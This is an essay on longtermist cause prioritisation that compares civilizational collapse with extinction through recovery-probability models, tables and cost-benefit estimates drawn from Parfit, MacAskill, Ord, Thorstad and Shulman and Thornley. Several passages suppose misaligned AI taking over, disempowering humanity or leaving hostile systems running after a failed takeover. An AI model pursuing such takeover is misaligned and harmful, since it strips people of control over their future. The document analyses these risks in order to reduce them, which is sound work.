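A funder could spend the same money on manuals for survivors or on making an AI disaster less likely. The choice depends partly on how much of humanity's future a collapse would destroy, compared with extinction.

### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, though he thought most people would think the opposite.

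He reasoned that killing the last 1% of people would prevent civilization's possible future, which could be far longer than its past. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization is only a few thousand years old.

Parfit expected two very different groups to agree. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the total amount of happiness, would count the loss of all the happy lives that people could have lived. People who care more about science, art and progress towards a just world would mourn the loss of what later centuries could have achieved.

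Parfit argued that a war that kills everyone would be far worse than one that kills 99% of people, and many longtermists concluded that preventing extinction should come first. But the comparison depends on the surviving 1% recovering, which Parfit does not discuss in that passage. If Hoyle was right that industry gets only one chance, the survivors would never have the long civilized history that Parfit had in mind, and the smaller war would be almost as bad for the long run as extinction.

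### Collapse as a share of extinction

Combining Parfit's comparison with MacAskill's model of reruns gives a measure of the loss, though neither of them made this calculation. It assumes that nearly all the value of the future depends on reaching lasting safety. As before, p₁ and p₂ are the existential risks in the first run and the rerun. R is the chance that survivors of a collapse recover.

- Without a collapse, people reach safety with probability 1 − p₁.
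- After a collapse, they reach it with probability R(1 − p₂).
- After extinction, the probability is zero.

The loss from a collapse, as a share of the loss from extinction, is therefore:

early collapse: 1 − R(1 − p₂) ÷ (1 − p₁)

An early collapse is one that comes before people have built superintelligence and survived it. A late collapse comes afterwards, when they have already got through the risk p₁:

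late collapse: 1 − R(1 − p₂)

The table uses 17% for both p₁ and p₂, close to Ord's estimate of one in six for the total existential risk this century.

| Chance of recovery (R) | Loss from an early collapse | How much likelier than extinction it must be to matter as much | Loss from a late collapse | How much likelier than extinction it must be to matter as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 20 times | 21% | 5 times |
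| 90% | 10% | 10 times | 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 50% | 2 times | 59% | 1.7 times |

If the chance of recovery (R) falls from 95% to 90%, the weight of an early collapse doubles, because the chance of failing to recover rises from 5% to 10%. MacAskill's 2022 estimates were roughly 95% for a world with easy fossil fuels and 90% for one without. The same fall adds only four percentage points to the loss from a late collapse, because most of that loss comes from having to face superintelligence again.

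The table also shows when Parfit's claim holds. If R is 95%, the long-run difference between the war that kills 99% and the war that kills everyone is 19 times the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. If R is 50%, the two differences are equal, and if R is lower, Parfit's ordering is wrong.

Since p₁ and p₂ are the same in the table, they cancel out for an early collapse. The loss is larger if a rerun is more dangerous. With the figures from MacAskill's example, a 5% risk now and a 20% risk in a rerun, an early collapse causes 20% as much loss as extinction even if R is 95%.

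If a rebuilt civilization would handle AI more safely, the formula can imply that a collapse improves humanity's long-run chances, which few people would accept. Suppose someone thinks today's civilization has a 50% chance of ruining itself with AI, and that a later, more careful one would have a 20% chance. With R at 95%, survivors of a collapse would have a 76% chance of reaching safety, compared with 50% for people today. The 20% is a guess about a civilization nobody has seen, and the result doesn't justify welcoming a disaster that kills billions of people. Still, people who are very pessimistic about AI may have little long-run reason to fear an early collapse, so their reason to prevent one would be the deaths it would cause.

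A failed AI takeover complicates the calculation because it also gives survivors evidence about how hard alignment had been all along. In the earlier example, it raised their estimate of the risk in the next attempt from 10% to 83%, which would leave them only a 16% chance of both recovering and reaching safety. Most of the drop in their chances would come from that evidence, not from damage done by the collapse.

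Death tolls are a poor guide to R. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that two catastrophes with similar losses could lead to very different futures if only one leaves survivors with the knowledge and capacity to rebuild. A disaster that killed fewer people but left hostile AI systems running could therefore be worse in the long run than a pandemic that killed more.

### How much likelier is collapse than extinction?

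Whether a collapse is 20 times as likely as extinction depends on the cause. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* collects published estimates for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI.

Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next 100 years at about 5%, and the existential risk from nuclear war at 0.1%. If every such war caused an early collapse and the chance of recovery (R) was 95%, the long-run loss would equal that of a 0.25% chance of extinction, which is more than Ord's 0.1%. But many such wars would not cause a collapse, because most of the world's factories would still be working.

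The estimated existential risk from nuclear war rises if we count collapses that happen after superintelligence. MacAskill supposes a 5% chance that a nuclear war after superintelligence causes a catastrophic setback, and a 10% existential risk when civilization redevelops. That adds 0.5 percentage points to Ord's 0.1% estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war, making the total six times as large.

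Collapse matters less for pandemics, judging by a survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes. The median estimates were a 10% chance that an engineered pandemic would kill at least a billion people by 2100 and a 2% chance that one would cause extinction. On those estimates, a pandemic that kills at least a billion people but leaves survivors is four times as likely as extinction, though many pandemics of that size would not cause a collapse. MacAskill thinks the worst engineered pandemics would usually leave survivors, which would make the ratio higher. The survey is old and informal, so it is weak evidence either way.

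AI is the hardest case to assess, because the published estimates concern only the worst outcomes. Ord estimates a 10% existential risk from AI over a century. In a 2022 survey, the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment. If that 5% is right, an early collapse with a 95% chance of recovery would have to be certain to matter as much as those outcomes. A late collapse would need a probability of about 24%. If the chance of recovery were 50%, a 10% chance of an early collapse would be enough.

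For nuclear war, the risk of collapse may matter more to the long run than the risk of extinction, but for AI it probably doesn't, unless recovery is much less likely than Rodriguez and MacAskill think. AI-caused collapse still adds to the long-run risk. If the chance of recovery is 95%, a 10% chance of an early AI-caused collapse is as bad for the long run as another half a percentage point of extinction risk.

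### Cutting the first risk or the setbacks

MacAskill also asked whether cutting p, the existential risk in each run, or q, the chance of a setback, does more to prevent an eventual existential catastrophe. For small cuts of the same size:

value of cutting p ÷ value of cutting q = (1 − q) ÷ (p(1 − p))

The table shows how many times more a one-point cut in p achieves than a one-point cut in q.

| Existential risk per run (p) | q is 10% | q is 50% | q is 90% |
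|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.9 | 10.5 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 10.0 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 25% | 4.8 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

Cutting p usually does more good than cutting q, because people face p in every run, while q matters only if it leads to another run. The main exception is when setbacks are very likely. If p is 10%, q has to be above 91% for cutting q to do more good, and if p is 50%, q has to be above 75%. The advantage of cutting p shrinks as p rises towards 50%, because each rerun that people avoid would have been more dangerous.

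Ord, commenting on the draft, suggested that proportional cuts might be a more natural comparison, since doubling the money for a problem might halve a risk instead of reducing it by a fixed number of percentage points. Comparing proportional cuts narrows the gap between the value of reducing p and the value of reducing q when setbacks are common. If p is 10% and q is 50%, cutting p by one percentage point does 5.6 times as much good as cutting q by one point, but halving p does only 1.6 times as much good as halving q.

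If some recoveries fail, and each failure counts as an existential catastrophe, the chance of eventual catastrophe becomes:

E = (p + (1 − p)q(1 − R)) ÷ (1 − (1 − p)qR)

With p and q both at 10%, cutting each by one point has these effects:

| Chance of recovery (R) | Fall in E from cutting p | Fall in E from cutting q | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.09 points | 0.11 points | 10 |
| 95% | 1.08 points | 0.15 points | 7 |
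| 90% | 1.07 points | 0.20 points | 5 |
| 50% | 0.99 points | 0.54 points | 1.8 |

Doubts about recovery therefore make preventing setbacks much more important, but cutting q by a point doesn't matter more than cutting p by a point in any of these cases. These comparisons ignore cost. If R is 95% and cutting q by a point costs less than a seventh as much as cutting p by a point, preventing setbacks is the better use of money. Much of the work on AI safety would cut p and q together, because preventing a takeover attempt removes both the chance that it succeeds and the chance that it fails but wrecks the power grid.

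### What kind of society comes back

The discussion so far assumes that a rebuilt civilization would be worth as much as the present one would have been. MacAskill suspects that a difference in quality between them could matter at least as much as the added existential risk, though he is unsure which civilization would be better.

The present world is unusually liberal and democratic by historical standards, so a rebuilt one would probably be less so. MacAskill adds that a collapse after superintelligence is more likely in a liberal world than in an authoritarian one, because more people would be free to cause it. Collapses would then tend to destroy better-than-average societies. He admits that the case is not very strong and that living in a liberal society might bias people towards it. One reader pointed out that a collapse could also free people from a terrible regime they would otherwise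 never escape.

The effect is easy to add to the loss formula. Let k be the value of the future that a rebuilt civilization would create, divided by the value of the future that ours would:

early collapse: 1 − kR(1 − p₂) ÷ (1 − p₁)

If a rebuilt society's future is 10% worse (k = 0.9), the loss from an early collapse with R at 95% rises from 5% to about 15%, and the loss from a late collapse rises from 21% to 29%. A slightly worse society could therefore matter more than a fall in R from 95% to 90%, but nobody has estimated k.

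Some longtermists would say that k hardly matters. Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which tells people acting for the general good to maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule makes most sense if almost every future is either excellent or close to worthless. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, examines three arguments for that view:

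- Any reasonably good society might gradually improve until it was close to the best possible. Even a permanent dictator, on this view, would eventually learn what is good and pursue it. But a dictator could learn what is good and not care, or avoid finding out.
- Value might have an upper limit that most surviving civilizations would nearly reach. But suffering probably has no such limit, so futures could still differ greatly in how bad they were.
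- The best use of resources might be thousands of times better than ordinary uses, leaving everything else close to worthless. The essay is undecided about this claim, but adds that different groups might divide up space, with only some using their share in the best way.

If the first argument were right, a harsh rebuilt society would eventually correct itself, and k would be close to 1. The objections to this argument are convincing, particularly for a society whose rulers can use advanced AI to stay in power.

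*Beyond Existential Risk* illustrates the problem with Maxipok with a hypothetical world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero but permanently make the future 5% worse. Under Maxipok, people should create this government, even though doing so would lower the expected value of the future from 99% to 95% of its full value.

The essay recommends giving priority to any event where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. A 2% chance of an early collapse that loses 5% as much value as extinction exactly meets that threshold. If k is 0.9, the same collapse reaches about three times the threshold.

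### If the danger never ends

Thorstad asks what the future is worth if people can never reach lasting safety, and *High risk, low reward* develops the argument. In the simplest model, every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r:

expected value of the future = v(1 − r) ÷ r

If r is 20%, the whole future is worth only four centuries like this one, and if r is 0.1%, it is worth nearly a thousand. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f × v whatever r is, because a higher r means more risk to remove but a less valuable future to protect. Halving this century's risk from 20% to 10% therefore does as much good as halving it from 2% to 1%, and removing it entirely is worth one century of human life.

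The answer changes if the risk will soon fall. If it stays at r for N centuries and then drops to a low level, the gain comes mostly from the chance of reaching the safe period:

gain = f × v × (1 − (1 − r)^N) + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × value of the safe future

With r at 20%, this formula gives the following values for cutting this century's risk by a tenth:

| Length of the dangerous period | 1% risk per century afterwards | 0.01% risk per century afterwards |
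|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 centuries of value | 160 centuries of value |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 27 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The gain is enormous only if the danger is short and near-complete safety follows it. Thorstad doubts that the evidence supports this. MacAskill's late-collapse scenario gives his doubt some support, because the people in it have aligned superintelligence and are still in serious danger. Reruns also make the dangerous period longer in total, which lowers the value of getting through any one part of it.

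Thorstad's model treats every existential catastrophe as extinction, so it does not directly show how bad a collapse would be. But if the risk stays at 20% per century, this century alone accounts for a fifth of the expected value of the whole future. The lives of people now alive are then a large part of what a collapse would destroy, and Parfit's billion years no longer affect the argument.

### Billions of deaths

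Shulman and Thornley think governments can justify a large effort to prevent global catastrophes without considering the long-run future. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. From Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they get a 17% risk of such a catastrophe in the next 100 years. On that estimate, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within a decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

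They propose a set of measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years, including new vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new germs, nuclear arms control and AI safety research. They assume that these would cut the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then takes three steps:

1. A catastrophe that kills 5 billion of 9 billion people kills five-ninths of Americans on average, so the measures would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
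2. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If all the benefit comes after ten years, discounting it at 7% a year leaves $646 billion.

The benefit is well above the cost. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive. Their share of the benefit, roughly $517 billion, would justify the spending by itself.

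The estimate that the measures would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points is a judgement, and it is the argument's weak point. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining many worlds that fit what people now know, and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. At a cost of $400 billion, the spending is worthwhile only if the true cut is at least about 0.06 percentage points. But they made cautious assumptions elsewhere, and their best guess is a cut of 0.5 percentage points.

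On this reasoning, the chance of recovery hardly matters. A disaster that kills 99% of people is 99% as bad as one that kills everyone, so the difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of people is 99 times the difference between that war and one that kills everyone. AI disasters short of extinction would deserve almost as much attention as extinction if they killed nearly as many people, and far more if they were also much more likely.

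Shulman and Thornley also think the usual longtermist argument would require too much of people now. If losing future generations would be overwhelmingly bad, governments should impose extreme sacrifices for a tiny cut in existential risk, and voters would not accept that. Ord doesn't think the argument goes too far. He thinks that on many moral views, including some based on humanity's past, it would be especially bad for one generation to end the human story, which would justify a lot of extra effort to prevent it.

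### The shift away from extinction

Longtermists themselves have been moving away from putting extinction first. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, describes a shift over the past few years towards risks such as extreme concentration of power. She suggests three changes in the world that might justify it:

- AI systems understand what people want better than many expected ten years ago, so alignment looks more promising.
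- AI has progressed steadily and fairly fast, which gives ambitious people time to plan to control it but gives governments little time to adapt.
- The US government seems more opposed to AI safety laws, and less respectful of the separation of powers, than she would have expected.

Hutchinson is unsure how far to follow the trend, because some of its causes are not evidence that it is right. For instance, safety advocates now work with many people who do not share their concern for the distant future and who find concentrated power a more believable threat than extinction. She also has a strong intuition that the effects of most actions fade over centuries, while the effect of preventing extinction lasts indefinitely.

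If civilization recovers from a collapse, the long-run effects might wash out. Hutchinson treats humanity as fairly resilient even to shocks that kill the vast majority of people, which is why she sees misaligned AI as the most likely cause of extinction. The main reasons the effects might last are resource depletion, the chance of a repeat, and the character of the rebuilt society. One commenter applied Thorstad's point to extinction too, arguing that preventing it now only delays it unless the risk later becomes permanently low.

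MacAskill replied that AI safety is mostly about who guides the future, since a misaligned AI that took control would probably still spread to the stars. He estimated a less than 1% chance of an event by 2100 that stops life from Earth ever spreading to the stars, and a more than 50% chance of an event that meaningfully changes the long-run value of civilization. If AI did disempower humanity, he thought humans would more likely than not survive past 2100, because keeping them alive would take a tiny share of the solar system's resources. Another commenter thought a takeover would probably kill either under 5% or over 95% of people, and that a death toll around 35% was implausible.

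Part of MacAskill's case is that if a pandemic killed everyone, another species capable of advanced technology would probably evolve while the Earth was still habitable. Hoyle rejected this idea. If MacAskill is right, extinction is less than a total loss, and collapse looks worse in comparison. Suppose the successors' prospects were worth half as much as ours. Extinction would then destroy half the future's value, and an early collapse with R at 95% would be 10% as bad as extinction instead of 5%.

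The shift has not made collapse a priority. In February 2026 MacAskill asked 16 people at a meeting on existential security to rank nine areas of work. They ranked concentration of power first, misaligned AI second and biological risk fifth. The nine did not include recovery from collapse or nuclear war. As MacAskill said, the sample was tiny and probably unrepresentative.

### What to pay for

The table shows what each reason for caring about a collapse implies for spending.

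| What matters most | AI disasters short of extinction | Protecting infrastructure | Preparing for recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| The long-run future, with R near 95% | Secondary to extinction and permanent loss of control | Worthwhile, especially after superintelligence | A small, cheap programme |
| The long-run future, with R near 50% | About half as important as extinction | A high priority | A high priority, if it would work |
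| The quality of the future | Important, especially if liberal societies would fall | Worthwhile | Laws, history and political ideas as well as technical manuals |
| This century, because the danger never ends | In proportion to the harm they do now | A high priority | Very little |
| People now alive | In proportion to deaths | A high priority, since it prevents famine | Food, water and medicine for the first years |

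If the chance of recovery, R, is already 95%, preparing for recovery has limited value. With a 2% chance of an early collapse, making recovery certain would be worth as much as cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Reducing existential risk from AI from Ord's estimate of 10% to 9.9% would achieve the same.

Some preparations are cheap enough that they may still be worth buying. A thousand sets of practical books would cost about $100 million. If they raised R by a tenth of a percentage point, they would do as much for the long run as cutting the chance of extinction by 20 in a million. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumption, their measures would cut the risk of a global catastrophe by about 0.25 in a million for each $100 million. On these guesses, the books would do at least 80 times as much for the long run per dollar. But they would save almost nobody now alive,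 and nobody knows whether they would raise R at all.

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would never fund the books, because it discounts distant benefits. At 3% a year, a $1 trillion benefit 1,000 years from now is worth about 15 cents today. Shulman and Thornley therefore class refuges, where trained people could wait out a catastrophe and then help to rebuild, as "pure longtermist goods". They think governments should spend only as much on refuges as citizens are willing to pay, and that longtermists should try to increase that willingness.

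Protecting infrastructure has broader support, because it helps both people now alive and their descendants. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (2021) compares preparing for a worldwide loss of industry with spending on AI safety. Its two models draw thousands of random combinations of plausible inputs. The first relies partly on a poll of people at an effective altruism conference, and the second uses inputs supplied by one of the researchers. Both models gave at least a 99% chance that the next dollar would do more long-run good spent on preparation than on AI safety. After $30 million had been spent on preparation, that chance fell to about 88% in the first model and 50% in the second.

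Those percentages reflect the inputs people chose, and the researchers expected uncertainty in the models themselves to lower them. One of the researchers was Denkenberger, whose organisation, ALLFED, works on these preparations. AI has also advanced a great deal since 2021. The general result is more believable than the exact figures: preparation is a good buy for the first few million dollars, because few people were working on the problem, and much less clearly so afterwards.

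If superintelligence settles the long-term future, longtermists should spend their money before it arrives. MacAskill thinks the possibility of a late collapse is a reason to keep some for after it arrives, when there would still be wars and pandemics to prevent. One reader objected that a world with aligned superintelligence would be so rich that money saved today would add little, and that a collapse would probably wipe out the savings. The objection applies well to cash, but much less to books, seed stores and spare transformers, which people have to put in place before the collapse.
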